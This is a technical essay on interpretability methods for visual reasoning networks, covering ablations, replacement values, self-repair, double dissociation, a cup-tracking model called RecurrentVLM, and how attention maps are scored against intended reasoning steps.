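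Vaishnav and Serre tested their network on the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test, a set of 23 yes/no tasks with simple shapes. Eleven tasks ask whether shapes are the same, and the other 12 ask how they are arranged. They removed five parts one at a time and trained the network again with 1,000 images per task. The parts were the attention weighting, the comparison of stored vectors, the controller's contribution to the final decision, a gate on the stored vectors, and instance normalisation. Removing the controller's contribution hurt performance most on the same-different tasks. Removing the normalisation also hurt performance on the arrangement tasks, which are normally easy, and they report that without it the network struggled to learn even simple relations.

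Instance normalisation subtracts the mean from each feature map and divides the result by the map's standard deviation, separately for each image. A map with the values 2, 4 and 6 becomes −1.2, 0 and 1.2, and so does a map with the values 4, 8 and 12. The operation discards overall strength and keeps the pattern. It doesn't select or store anything, and it happens once, before the first attention step.

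Removing normalisation causes a large drop in score, although nobody considers it a main step of visual reasoning. The size of a drop therefore doesn't measure a component's share in the reasoning. Normalisation probably matters because training works badly when the query and the image features differ too much in scale. A large drop after removing attention may also mean that the network became hard to train, and the score alone can't distinguish this from the loss of a reasoning step.

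Another comparison in the paper tests attention more directly, but it removes both attention and memory. GAMR's accuracy was 35.6% higher in relative terms than this variant's on the same-different tasks, a gap like that between 66% and 90%, and 10.4% higher on the arrangement tasks. The variant compares all 64 image locations with each other, which makes 4,096 pairs, whereas GAMR compares only four stored vectors, or 16 pairs. The gain could come from attention, from memory, or just from having fewer pairs to compare. GAMR had a smaller lead, 11.1% on the same-different tasks and 4.5% on the arrangement tasks, over a variant that kept the memory but replaced the guided attention with self-attention, in which the image features serve as their own query.

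*MAREO* (Vaishnav and Serre, 2022), an earlier version of the work, describes a different attention module and a different normalisation. It gives leads of 8% and 20% on the same-different tasks, where the later paper gives 11.1% and 35.6%. Normalisation was vital in the earlier version too. But the two papers list the same nine accuracies for transfer between tasks, to the second decimal, so the later one is not an independent replication.

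### A memory model without its memory

The Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN) has an external memory that its designers intended for learning abstract rules. It receives objects one at a time, compares each with those stored earlier, and gives its recurrent controller only the results of the comparisons. It generalised well to new shapes. *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks* (Kerg and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the memory was the reason, using a network called CoRelNet that has neither the memory nor the recurrence. CoRelNet computes the similarity of every pair of objects with a dot product and feeds the resulting table into an ordinary feedforward network.

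For a sequence with the pattern ABA, the table looks roughly like this before normalisation, with 1 for identical objects and 0 for different ones:

| | A | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The table is the same whatever shapes A and B are, so a rule learned from it also applies to shapes that weren't in the training data. CoRelNet beat ESBN on each of seven tasks with new shapes, averaged over 10 seeds. It scored 94.7% at judging whether two objects are the same, while ESBN scored 60.9%. ESBN's scores on this task had a spread of 18 points, so its runs must have differed widely.

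*The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (2023) points out that when ESBN retrieves from its memory, it in effect computes one row of CoRelNet's table. CoRelNet makes the same comparisons in parallel, which also avoids the difficulty of training a network through many recurrent steps. The ablation therefore removed the storage and the sequence but kept the comparison, which seems to have been what mattered. This result doesn't show that the memory was useless. CoRelNet can do without storage only because all the objects are available at once and their number is fixed. A COG network needs storage because it receives the circle several images before the square.

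Kerg and colleagues also tried a more flexible way of comparing objects, which multiplied the two objects by separate learned matrices before taking the dot product. Training could have recovered the original comparison by making the two matrices equal, but it didn't, and the network generalised less well. Likewise, a network that scores poorly after an ablation may still be able to represent a good solution that training doesn't find.

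Results from MAC call for similar caution about memory. In two variants, Hudson and Manning had the write unit replace the old memory with the newly retrieved information, either directly or after a linear transformation, instead of combining the two. With the transformation, accuracy fell only from 98.9% to 98.5% on the full data and from 84.5% to 83.7% on a tenth of it. Yet some CLEVR questions are about whether two separately described objects have the same colour, and the natural procedure is to find the first object, hold its colour, and find the second. This is difficult if the first object is lost from memory as soon as the network retrieves something else. The reduced network might attend to both objects in the same step, since the read unit can average over several regions and still has access to the previous memory when choosing them. The standard network might do this too, or it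 might hold the first colour as intended, and the nearly equal scores are compatible with both.

### Controls in a 2026 ablation

*Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?* (Rosario, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how additional controls can make a retraining ablation more informative. The study tested ten models on the Rotating Snakes, a still picture whose rings seem to turn when the viewer's eyes move. It imitated small eye movements by shifting the picture, then correlated the motion each model estimated with the rotation that people see, on a scale from −1 to 1. Only the Dual model came close to human perception, and it still gave the wrong direction of rotation for many red–green versions of the picture.

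The Dual model has two parallel pathways, one that detects moving patterns of light and dark and one that extracts more complex motion features from colour images. A recurrent attention stage then combines local motion signals over six iterations. Rosario and colleagues removed each pathway in turn and retrained the model. Each removal substantially reduced the match with human perception, but the model's output for real rotation remained accurate. The reduced models had therefore not simply failed to learn about motion. A COG tester could run a similar control by checking that a network without the vSTM still answers questions about the current image.

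Rosario and colleagues also retrained two rival models on the Dual model's training data. Both still matched human perception much less well, so the data alone don't explain the Dual model's result. But when they left out both the scenes with untextured objects and those with shiny or transparent objects, the full architecture lost most of its match with human perception. If they had varied only the architecture, they would have attributed to the two pathways an effect that also depended on the training scenes.

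Rosario and colleagues state in their abstract that ablation analyses reveal recurrent attention to be "critical", but they did not retrain the model without it. Instead, they read out the trained model's motion estimate after each iteration and found that it matched human perception best after the sixth. Training had rewarded accurate estimates at every iteration, so some improvement from one iteration to the next is unsurprising. To test recurrence as they tested the pathways, they would have to train a model with one iteration and compare it with a six-iteration model, using the same data and a similar amount of computation.

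## Switching a component off in the trained network

A test-time ablation disables a component in a trained network without changing the weights. It tests the same network that the designers' claim is about, unlike a retraining ablation. The component's effect is the intact network's performance minus the ablated network's performance. If a COG network answers 94% of questions correctly, and 60% with its visual short-term memory (vSTM) disabled, the effect is 34 percentage points.

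A large effect from switching off a component is ambiguous, because the rest of the network was not trained to work without it. The network's answers may depend on information in the component, or the later layers may be receiving values that disrupt them regardless of what information the component held. As with retraining, the result depends heavily on what the tester puts in the component's place.

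### The replacement value

| Replacement | What the later layers receive | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 from every unit | 0 may be far from any normal value |
| Mean | Each unit's average over many inputs | The average may match no real input |
| Resampling | The values from a randomly chosen other input | The values carry false information |
| Counterfactual | The values from a matched input that differs in the tested variable | Good matches can be hard to construct |
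| Noise | The original values plus random numbers | Some information survives |
| Freezing | The values from an earlier step | The old content remains |

Setting a unit to zero can make it look important when it stores nothing. Suppose a unit u always sits between 4.9 and 5.1, whatever the images show. The next layer computes max(0, s + u − 5), where s is 1 if the square has the same colour as the last circle and 0 otherwise, and the network answers "yes" when the result is above 0.5. Since u is close to 5, the result is close to s and every answer is right. Setting u to zero changes the result to max(0, s − 5), which is always 0, so the network always answers "no" and its accuracy on balanced questions falls from 100% to 50%. Setting u to its mean of 5 instead leaves accuracy at 100%.

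*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in language models, describes the difference between zeroing and mean replacement by splitting a head's activity into a mean and a deviation that depends on the input. Zeroing removes both, while mean replacement removes only the deviation. The unit near 5 has a large mean and an uninformative deviation, so the two methods give completely different results.

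The two methods can also give different results in real models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the accuracy drops from the two methods in several language models. In five of them, the mean activations were close to zero and the drops correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, whose mean activations are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541. The study also shows why a random control matters. Replacing the activations of the selected units with their means lowered performance by 7.88% on average, while doing the same to randomly chosen units lowered it by 5.82%.

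Adding noise has the opposite weakness, because it may remove too little information. If a memory cell holds +1 for red and −1 for blue, and the tester adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, the sign is still right 84% of the time.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) divides the damage from an ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which may make the network respond as if to a different input or put it in a state that never occurred in training.

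Resampling the stored colour in the circle-and-square question shows how large the spoofing part can be. The new colour seldom matches the square, so the network nearly always answers "no", perhaps with 99% confidence, and is right half the time. Its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, is 0.01 when it is right and 4.61 when it is wrong, an average of 2.31. A replacement that left the network undecided, at 50% for each answer, would give a loss of 0.69. Both replacements remove all information about the circle, so the difference of 1.62 is due to spoofing. Accuracy would not show this difference because it is 50% in both cases.

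Li and Janson's remedy, optimal ablation, replaces the component with the constant that gives the lowest average loss. They find this constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean. No other replacement that is independent of the input can give a lower average loss, not even a random one. The expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from the constants it might take, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them.

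One test of optimal ablation used GPT-2 small and indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence with the name of the other person mentioned. For the median component, optimal ablation had 11.1% of the effect of zeroing, 17.7% of the effect of resampling and 33.0% of the effect of mean replacement, so most of what the older methods measured on this task was spoofing. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was also the closest to that of counterfactual replacement, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zeroing.

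Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place the different replacements on one scale. They take two inputs with opposite answers and call the midpoint of a unit's two values m. Δ is the unit's value on the other input minus its value on this one. Replacing the unit's activity with v then amounts to a dose

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ.

A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two inputs, and −1 gives the unit its value on the opposite input. Suppose the unit near 5 does carry a little information, with a value of 5.1 when the colours match and 4.9 when they don't. Zeroing it is a dose of −50 for a match and +50 for a mismatch. In both cases the later layers receive a "mismatch" signal 50 times its normal size, although the tester meant to remove the signal.

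No replacement is best for every question, and a result that holds with only one replacement is weak. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) therefore repeated its main zero ablations using means instead of zeros, and *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated one of its analyses with counterfactual, mean and zero replacement. Both studies concern language models, but the extra runs take little compute in any trained network.

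### One step or all of them

In a recurrent network, the tester also has to choose when to intervene. If the network spends five pondering steps on each of the four images used earlier (a red circle, a blue circle, a red square, and a blue square with a green circle), in that order, the blue circle is visible during steps 6 to 10.

Zeroing the vSTM at step 7 may have no effect even if the vSTM normally holds the colour, because the circle is still on the screen and the network can store it again. Zeroing it at step 12 deletes the trace permanently. Zeroing it at every step also disrupts anything the vSTM does within a single image, so a drop in accuracy would not show that the network needed it to remember earlier images. The most informative test of the claim about the circle is to zero the vSTM only at step 12, and to do the same on questions about the current image only.

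Freezing the vSTM gives a more specific prediction. The tester can set the input gate to zero from step 6 onwards and make the forget gate pass on the old content unchanged, so the vSTM keeps the red circle and doesn't store the blue one. If the network compares the square with a colour held in the vSTM, it should answer "yes" to the red square and "no" to the blue one, the reverse of its normal answers. General damage to the network is unlikely to cause this reversal. Testers also have to choose when to intervene and what replacement to use for the fast and slow states of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model.

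### Two copies of one memory

Suppose a COG network stores the circle's colour in both the vSTM and the controller, and either copy is enough for the right answer.

| Condition | Accuracy | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 94% | – |
| vSTM copy removed | 94% | 0 points |
| Controller copy removed | 94% | 0 points |
| Both copies removed | 52% | 42 points |

When the network holds more than one copy of the circle's colour, each copy looks unnecessary if the tester removes only one at a time. The tester can't remove the controller's copy by zeroing the whole controller, because the controller also steers attention and produces the answer. One option is to replace the controller's state with its state from a run in which only the circle's colour differs.

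This happens in the language model GPT-2 small. Three of its attention heads help supply the right name in the IOI task, and the model favours that name over the competing one by a margin of 2.57. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three heads changes the margin by only 0.28, because eight known backup heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

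Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in every measurement made on single components of the intact model. They therefore measure each candidate's effect twice, with the main heads in place and with them removed, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows. In the table above, the controller copy's effect grows from 0 to 42 points when the vSTM copy is removed. On the IOI task, a randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking from the intact model. The ranking failed when they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so it depends on which heads are missing and not just on the amount of damage. The method requires a known main component, which for COG would be the vSTM.

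A function can also involve far more components than a tester thinks to remove. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) studied induction heads, which look up what followed the current word the last time it occurred. Disabling the five clearest examples in each model removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the model's gain from repeated text. In one model, disabling a connected group of 443 of the 1,024 heads removed 97.1% of the gain, while disabling a control group of the same size drawn from the remaining heads removed 2.9%.

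### Self-repair

Researchers call it self-repair when later components change their behaviour after an ablation and make up for part of the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that disabling one attention layer of a language model made another compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and would give a network an obvious reason to learn backups.

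Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair by comparing how much a head directly adds to the score of the right word with how much the score falls when the head's output is replaced. If the head adds 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, then 0.3 has been repaired. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts. Sometimes the score rose after the ablation. Possibly 30% of the repair came from normalisation, a step that divides the model's activity by its overall size. Removing a head usually makes that activity smaller, so the division amplifies whatever is left, without any other component acting as a backup.

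Another part of the apparent compensation may come from removing something that a later component was opposing. Suppose an early component adds 1 to the score of the right word, and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the early component also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3, and it would look as if the later component had made up for the loss.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that this is the general explanation. They had four language models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried a little over half of the total effect on the verdict. They then gradually weakened the signal in these neurons and measured how much later units contributed. If a backup switched on, its contribution should stay flat at first and then jump. Instead, the contributions changed nearly linearly with the amount of weakening. Of 81 later units,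 52 opposed the signal in proportion to its strength, 16 reinforced it, and 13 showed no reliable slope. Lines fitted at three levels of weakening also predicted the contributions at levels in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, though the tasks and measures differ.

All 81 units had weights linking them to words for truth or falsity, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. But the account suggests that when two components seem to be backups for each other, removing just one can test this. Performance stays the same if the removed component is a redundant copy, but should improve if it counteracts the other.

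All these findings come from language models. A network like COG's has one more way to compensate for a switched-off component, because the next pondering step can read the same image again.

### Double dissociation

If switching off a component affects one task, that does not show the component is specific to that task. Neuropsychologists face the same problem with brain injuries, so they look for a double dissociation, in which damage to A impairs function 1 but not function 2, and damage to B does the reverse. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the example of damage to Broca's area, which impairs speech production, and damage to Wernicke's area, which impairs speech comprehension.

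For COG, the two functions might be remembering where the last circle was and remembering its colour. The numbers below are invented.

| Condition | Remembered location | Remembered colour |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 94% | 94% |
| vSTM zeroed between images | 40% | 91% |
| Controller reset between images | 90% | 45% |

The vSTM result alone would be a single dissociation. It could mean either that the vSTM holds locations or that any damage to the network impairs memory for locations first. The controller result rules out the second explanation, because switching off the controller impairs answers to colour questions but hardly affects answers to location questions. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends double dissociations for artificial networks for the same reason.

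The table would establish that the two kinds of question depend on the vSTM and the controller to very different degrees. But a double dissociation doesn't prove that the network has two separate modules. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites many older studies in which double dissociations arose in distributed networks without separable components.

Two functions can be separable even when disabling units reveals no double dissociation between them. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks. They tried to separate a task of responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus from one of judging which of two stimuli is stronger. Their index of double dissociation is higher when the damage to each task is selective and lower when it also impairs the other task. In networks with the tanh activation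 function, disabling groups of units gave an index of 0.00. The researchers then trained a rotation of the hidden state so that some of its new coordinates were enough for one task and others for the other task. Zeroing these coordinates at every time step gave an index of 0.37, and a more flexible linear transformation gave 0.47. The two functions were largely separable, but along directions in the hidden state that combine multiple units.

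A trained rotation can pick up parasite features. Ablation gives some protection against this, because zeroing a direction the network doesn't use should not hurt its performance.

### Following a ball under swapped cups

Ye and colleagues combined most of these methods in their study of the shell game, in which their model, RecurrentVLM, has to predict where the hidden ball is after the cups have been swapped. The intended procedure only requires storing the ball's position and updating it after each swap. If the ball starts on the left, swapping the left and middle cups moves it to the middle, and then swapping the middle and right cups moves it to the right. No single frame shows the answer, and a random guess among three cups is right a third of the time.

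*Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) introduced one of the two benchmarks, VET-Bench, and found that all the models it tested performed near chance. Some models described the whole shuffle only as cups moving around. Models that write out long reasoning now do better. By doing so, GPT-6 Sol reached 97% on games with 50 swaps in Ye and colleagues' tests, but Claude Opus 5.5 reached only 40%.

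RecurrentVLM answers with a single token and has to track the ball internally. Its base is Qwen3.5-4B, which has eight attention layers and 24 Gated DeltaNet layers that carry a simpler recurrent state. An attention layer keeps a cache of keys and values from earlier frames. It computes a query for each part of the current frame and compares it with the cached keys. The better a key matches, the more its value contributes to the result.

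A standard layer computes them from its input. Once it has combined a swap with the ball's old position, the result is available only to the layers above, so each further swap has to be handled higher up and the model eventually runs out of layers. Ye and colleagues instead compute the keys and values of finished frames from the layer's output z, using the layer's existing weight matrices:

k = W_K z̄ and v = W_V z̄,

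where z̄ is the normalised output. At the next frame, the same layer can read its own previous result and update it again. The update happens once per frame group, which is one image in the 50-swap games and two video frames (a quarter of a second) in the cup videos. Unlike COG's vSTM, the cache keeps an entry for every earlier group.

The model was also trained to report the ball's position after every frame group, so it is unsurprising that it represents this position at each step, whereas the same finding would be a discovery in the COG network. But training did not specify where the model should store the position or how it should update it.

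| Condition | 5 swaps | 10 swaps | 50 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| RecurrentVLM | 100% | 99.6% | 99% |
| Trained without the recurrent cache, 2,500 steps | 90% | 32.0% | 37% |
| Trained without the recurrent cache, 5,000 steps | 100% | 91.6% | 38% |
| Recurrent cache switched off at test time | 34% | 34.8% | 30% |
| Only the last 8 frame groups kept at test time | 98% | 99.6% | 91% |
| Only the last 4 frame groups kept at test time | 38% | 91.8% | 55% |

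RecurrentVLM trained for 2,500 steps on games with at most 30 swaps and scored 99% on games with 50, so what it learned carries over to longer games. Running the whole baseline model twice, as in a looped transformer, gave only 42%. The second pass adds depth but does not add an update from one frame to the next.

With five swaps, the two kinds of ablation give very different results. A model trained for long enough without the recurrent cache loses nothing, but RecurrentVLM loses 66 points when Ye and colleagues switch its cache off. The trained model therefore depends on the cache even though games this short don't require it. Part of the drop may be spoofing, because if "off" means returning to keys and values computed from the input, the layers receive a kind of entry for past frames that they never received in training.

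The results for a shortened cache fit the intended procedure less well. In the 50-swap games, each frame group contains one swap, so a player who remembers the latest position needs only the latest group. Yet keeping only the last four groups in the cache lowers accuracy to 55%. The model may combine several recent entries, or removing entries may disrupt how it distributes attention.

### Which part holds the ball's position

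To find out what the cache contains, Ye and colleagues stopped game A midway and copied in the cache from game B. Afterwards, 98% of the answers followed B. Copying only the entries of the latest frame group switched 83%, which suggests that most of the information is in those entries. The Gated DeltaNet layers could also have held the position, but copying the state of all 24 switched no answers, which showed that they did not. Swapping COG's whole hidden state tells us little by comparison, because that state is the model's entire memory.

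This emphasis on the latest state makes RecurrentVLM worse at questions about the order of events. After training on a general video benchmark, it scored 7.7 points below the baseline on those questions, but 5.8 points above it on questions about adversarial actions, which depend on the state after an action.

Ye and colleagues then disabled individual heads in attention layer 4, which has 16. Disabling any one of six heads lowered accuracy on 50-swap games from 99% to between 28% and 57%, so these six evidently do not back each other up. But disabling a single head in layer 3 or 5 could also lower accuracy to as low as 60%, so layer 4 differs less from its neighbours than it first seems.

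Small faults also add up over long games. If each update goes wrong with probability ε and moves the ball to one of the other two cups at random, the chance of a right answer after n swaps is 1/3 + 2/3 · (1 − 1.5ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.01, that chance is only 65% after 50 swaps, so a head whose removal causes one error in a hundred updates would look very important. For the six heads in layer 4, however, the model lost the ball after the first few swaps, which suggests a larger fault than a slow build-up of small errors.

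Linear probes for three variables gave these accuracies in the trained model:

| Point in layer 4 | Current swap | Old position | New position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 100% | 37% | 38% |
| After attention | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| After the feedforward part | 100% | 100% | 99% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that the feedforward part computes the new position from the swap, which is readable at the input, and the old position, which becomes readable once attention has read the cache. But attention has probably done part of the update already, because a linear probe can read the new position with 95% accuracy before the feedforward part runs. With three cups, there are nine combinations of swap and old position. If the activity held only separate codes for these two variables, a linear probe could get the new position right for at most eight of the nine, or 89%.

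A copy of the model from partway through training gives better evidence for the feedforward part. This copy got 50% of the positions right on swaps 31 to 50. Its accuracy rose to 82% when Ye and colleagues gave it the final feedforward weights from layer 4 and the three layers below, but only to 60% with the final attention weights.

They also checked whether the model's answer after each swap matched its own previous answer with the swap applied. This tests the rule even when the model has lost track of the ball, because correctly updating a wrong position still counts. The share of answers that matched rose from 28% at training step 1,000 to 92% at step 1,240, before accuracy on long games had caught up. In the baseline, it stayed at 41%.

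The study concludes that all eight attention layers must recur for the model to learn the rule, but that after training the state "lives in attention layer 4 alone". The experiments don't fully support either claim. Ye and colleagues trained versions with recurrence only in layers 1–4, 3–6 or 5–8, and none learned the 50-swap games within 2,500 steps. Some might have succeeded with longer training, since the baseline needed more than 2,500 steps even for ten swaps. Versions with five, six or seven recurrent layers might also have succeeded, but the study didn't test them.

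With recurrence only in layers 1–4, the trained model still got 98.8% of positions right on swaps 31 to 50. Training with recurrence only in those layers had failed. Recurrence in layers 5–8 therefore seems to have helped the model learn something that it could later do without that recurrence.

Switching recurrence off in layer 4 alone reduced accuracy to 37.7%, close to chance, so recurrence in that layer is necessary in the trained model. This doesn't show that it is sufficient, because layers 1–3 were also recurrent in the successful test. The probe results suggest that layer 4's recurrence is what matters, since the old position is unreadable at the layer's input and readable after its attention. But the earlier layers' recurrence might still supply something else that the update needs, or hold the position in a form that a linear probe misses. Ye and colleagues report no test with recurrence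 only in layer 4. Such a test would require no new training, and neither would copying only that layer's cache from game B into game A.

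## Checking attention maps against the intended steps

Designers who say that a network solves its task step by step usually also say what it attends to, and in what order. Attention maps are the obvious place to check this, and they take almost no extra computation because the network computes the weights anyway. For the question about the last circle and the current square, spatial attention should fall on the circle while it is visible and on the square when it appears. But attention can fall on the right object without affecting the answer, and how a map looks depends partly on how the researcher draws it.

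### Recording and drawing the maps

At every pondering step of a COG network, a tester can save the 49 spatial weights, the scale and shift of each feature map, the weights on the words, and the most probable output words. The image activity is worth saving too, because spatial attention only multiplies it, so a weight of 0.5 on a cell with zero activity passes nothing on.

After four rounds of filtering and pooling, a cell's activity depends on an area of 46 by 46 pixels, about eight times the area of the patch it covers when the map is drawn over the image. A high weight on the circle's cell can therefore bring in features of an object next to it. Yang and colleagues write that the controller also receives the top layer's activity summed over all locations, but they don't specify whether the sum is taken before or after the spatial weights are applied. If it is taken before, every object's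 features reach the controller regardless of what the map shows. A tester can check the order in the public code.

For the spatial maps in the 2018 paper, Yang and colleagues average the map over all pondering steps and subtract that average from the map at each step. This makes shifts easier to see but can hide steady attention. Suppose cell A has a weight of 0.40 at all eight steps, while cell B has 0.05 at the third step and 0.01 at the others. B's average is 0.015, so its value at the third step is +0.035. A's value is 0 at every step, so it looks unattended, even though its weight at the third step is eight times B's.

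For feature attention, they average the activity over all feature maps, once with the attention and once without it. They divide each result by its own mean over the image and plot the difference. If feature attention raises the activity of four cells from 1, 1, 1, 1 to 3, 1, 1, 1, the plotted differences are +1 for the first cell and −0.33 for the other three. The activity of those three hasn't changed, but a reader would think the network had suppressed them.

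Averaging over the feature maps also hides which features the network emphasised. If the averaged map is bright at the small metal spheres, the network may have emphasised smallness, metal, roundness or just the spheres' colour. The saved scales and shifts are a better guide to which features it emphasised. Relative maps are fine for spotting changes, as long as the raw maps appear next to them on a common colour scale.

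### COG's published example

Yang and colleagues illustrate the procedure with one CLEVR question, which seems to ask whether a small metal sphere behind a red rubber object has the same colour as a large matte ball. The network takes eight pondering steps. Feature attention favours the small metal spheres while spatial attention favours the area behind the red object. The colour of the attended object, yellow, then appears among the output words. Later, feature attention moves to the large matte ball, and the network outputs the correct answer, "yes".

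The appearance of "yellow" is the most interesting part, because training never rewarded the network for naming an intermediate result. It suggests that the controller's state contained the first object's colour before the network attended to the second. But the figure lists the five most probable words at each step, and CLEVR has only 28 possible answers. If the words were ranked at random and independently at each step, "yellow" would have a 79% chance of appearing in the top five at least once in eight steps, and a 25% chance of ranking first at least once. A trained network's outputs aren't random, but the calculation shows why a word's probability and timing matter more than its presence in the list.

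The example also doesn't show whether the network carried out every intended step. A program has to find the red object before it can find what is behind it, but Yang and colleagues describe no step at which the network attends to the red object. The network may have located the red object and the area behind it in a single step, or it may have selected the yellow sphere in some other way.

One example can show that such an orderly sequence occurs, but not how often. If a network produced a sequence like this on only 5% of questions, a researcher looking through 20 examples would have a 64% chance of finding at least one. The example also comes from a network with eight pondering steps, while the best CLEVR network had twelve.

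An easy extension would be to render the scene again with a blue sphere. If the network carries out the steps as described, the middle word should change from "yellow" to "blue" and the answer should change to "no". If both objects are blue, the middle word should be "blue" and the answer "yes".

### Scoring maps over many questions

To find out how typical such an example is, a tester can score the maps against the region each step needs. COG's program gives every object's position, so for most steps the tester can use the object's cell as the region. The simplest score is the share of attention on that cell, averaged over many questions.

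A uniform map over 49 cells gives an object in one cell 1/49 of the attention, or about 2%. This baseline is too weak, because a network that attends to objects regardless of the question will easily beat it. Maps taken from other questions or other steps give stricter baselines. The figures below are invented.

| Map | Share of attention on the required object |
|---|---|
| The network's own map for that step | 60% |
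| Uniform map | 2% |
| Map from another question about the same images | 35% |
| Map from another pondering step of the same question | 55% |

This network attends to the objects the question is about, but hardly in the intended order. An attention map from the wrong step matches the intended step almost as well as the map from the right step does.

The tester also has to decide which pondering step belongs to which operation, since the list of operations doesn't specify this. Random attention can often pass a lenient rule that only requires attention to reach the first object at some step and the second at a later one. If attention picks one of three objects at random at each of five steps, it will visit the two required objects in the right order 54% of the time. The tester should either fix the matching on one set of questions and score the model on another, or apply the same lenient matching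 to the baselines.

### How people and models scored in AiR

In *AiR* (2020), Chen, Jiang and colleagues scored human and machine attention on GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs. Like CLEVR, GQA comes with a program for each question, and the researchers used it to determine which regions each step requires. "Select" requires all objects of the named category. "Filter" keeps those with the right attribute, "relate" adds the objects of a second category, and "compare" combines the regions from the earlier steps it depends on.

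When a question asks about an object that is missing from the image, there is no obvious region where attention should fall. For the question "Is there a red bottle on top of the table?" with the answer "no", Chen and colleagues counted attention as correct if it fell on objects from the 20 categories that most often occur together with bottles. In COG, a natural choice would be the objects that nearly match the description.

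The AiR-E metric standardises an attention map by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, then averages the result within a region. When attending to any one of several objects would be enough, it uses the highest score among them. A map unrelated to the regions scores about 0. Standardising removes information about how strong the attention is. If one of 49 cells stands out and all the others are equal, that cell scores √48 ≈ 6.9 whether its weight is 0.5 or 0.03. It's therefore useful to report the region's unstandardised share of attention as well.

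The table gives AiR-E for people, whose attention the researchers measured with eye tracking, and for two versions of MFB, a question-answering model. One version attends to detected objects and the other to grid cells.

| Operation | People, right answer | People, wrong answer | MFB, objects | MFB, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query (read off an attribute) | 4.17 | 2.03 | 3.80 | 0.75 |
| Verify | 3.58 | 2.51 | 2.56 | 0.01 |
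| Relate | 3.58 | 2.38 | 1.78 | 0.34 |
| Select | 2.95 | 1.98 | 1.37 | 0.20 |
| Filter | 2.93 | 1.76 | 1.29 | 0.18 |
| Compare | 2.72 | 1.86 | 1.06 | −0.04 |

People attended to the required regions much more when they answered correctly. The object version of MFB scored almost as well as people on "query", which usually ends a program, but far worse on "select" and "relate", which come earlier. Chen and colleagues also compared the scores step by step and again found that machine attention fit the regions close to the answer better than those of intermediate steps. A network's final map may therefore look right even when nothing in the network corresponds to the earlier steps.

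The grid version's performance on "compare" suggests that accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model attends to the right regions. Its attention fitted the required regions no better than an unrelated map would, yet its accuracy was 58.1%, against 59.3% for the object version. Both scores are low, probably with much of each due to guessing, but the gap should still be larger if MFB needed to attend to the right regions to compare objects. Within the object version, the correlation between AiR-E and a correct answer was 0.37 for "query", 0.05 for "relate" and −0.10 for "compare".

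The researchers also trained a model called UpDown to produce one map per step, placed on the required regions. Training only the maps lowered accuracy on GQA from 51.3% to 50.3%. Training the model to name the operation at each step as well raised it to 53.5%. But the model averages the maps from all steps into a single map before it weights the image for the answer. The order of the maps therefore can't affect the answer, even though they look like a procedure when viewed in sequence. In COG, each map affects the controller's next state, so the order can matter.

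### Steps with names

Some networks have labelled steps, which makes their attention maps easier to follow. Stack-NMN, by Hu and colleagues (2018), has separate modules with names such as Find, Filter and Compare. *Structure Learning for Neural Module Networks* (Pahuja, Fu and colleagues, 2019) describes in detail how it works. At each step, a controller computes one set of weights for the words of the question and another for the modules. Every module runs, and the network averages their results using the module weights. A stack stores the resulting attention maps so that later modules can use them.

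Hu and colleagues showed people the intermediate steps of Stack-NMN and of MAC, the network with separate control and memory states. They asked how clear the steps were and had people predict whether each network would answer correctly. People found Stack-NMN's steps clearer and predicted its successes and failures better. However, Stack-NMN is less accurate, scoring 91.4% on CLEVR in Pahuja and colleagues' reimplementation, compared with 98.9% for MAC.

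Predicting whether a network will answer correctly is a demanding test of whether an explanation is useful, provided that right and wrong answers are equally common among the examples. Otherwise, someone who always predicts success for Stack-NMN will be right 91% of the time. But people can predict well from an attention map that doesn't show what caused the answer. If an image is dark and cluttered, the network may fail to recognise the objects, and so both attend to the wrong one and answer wrongly. The map could then help people predict the error even though the misplaced attention didn't cause it.

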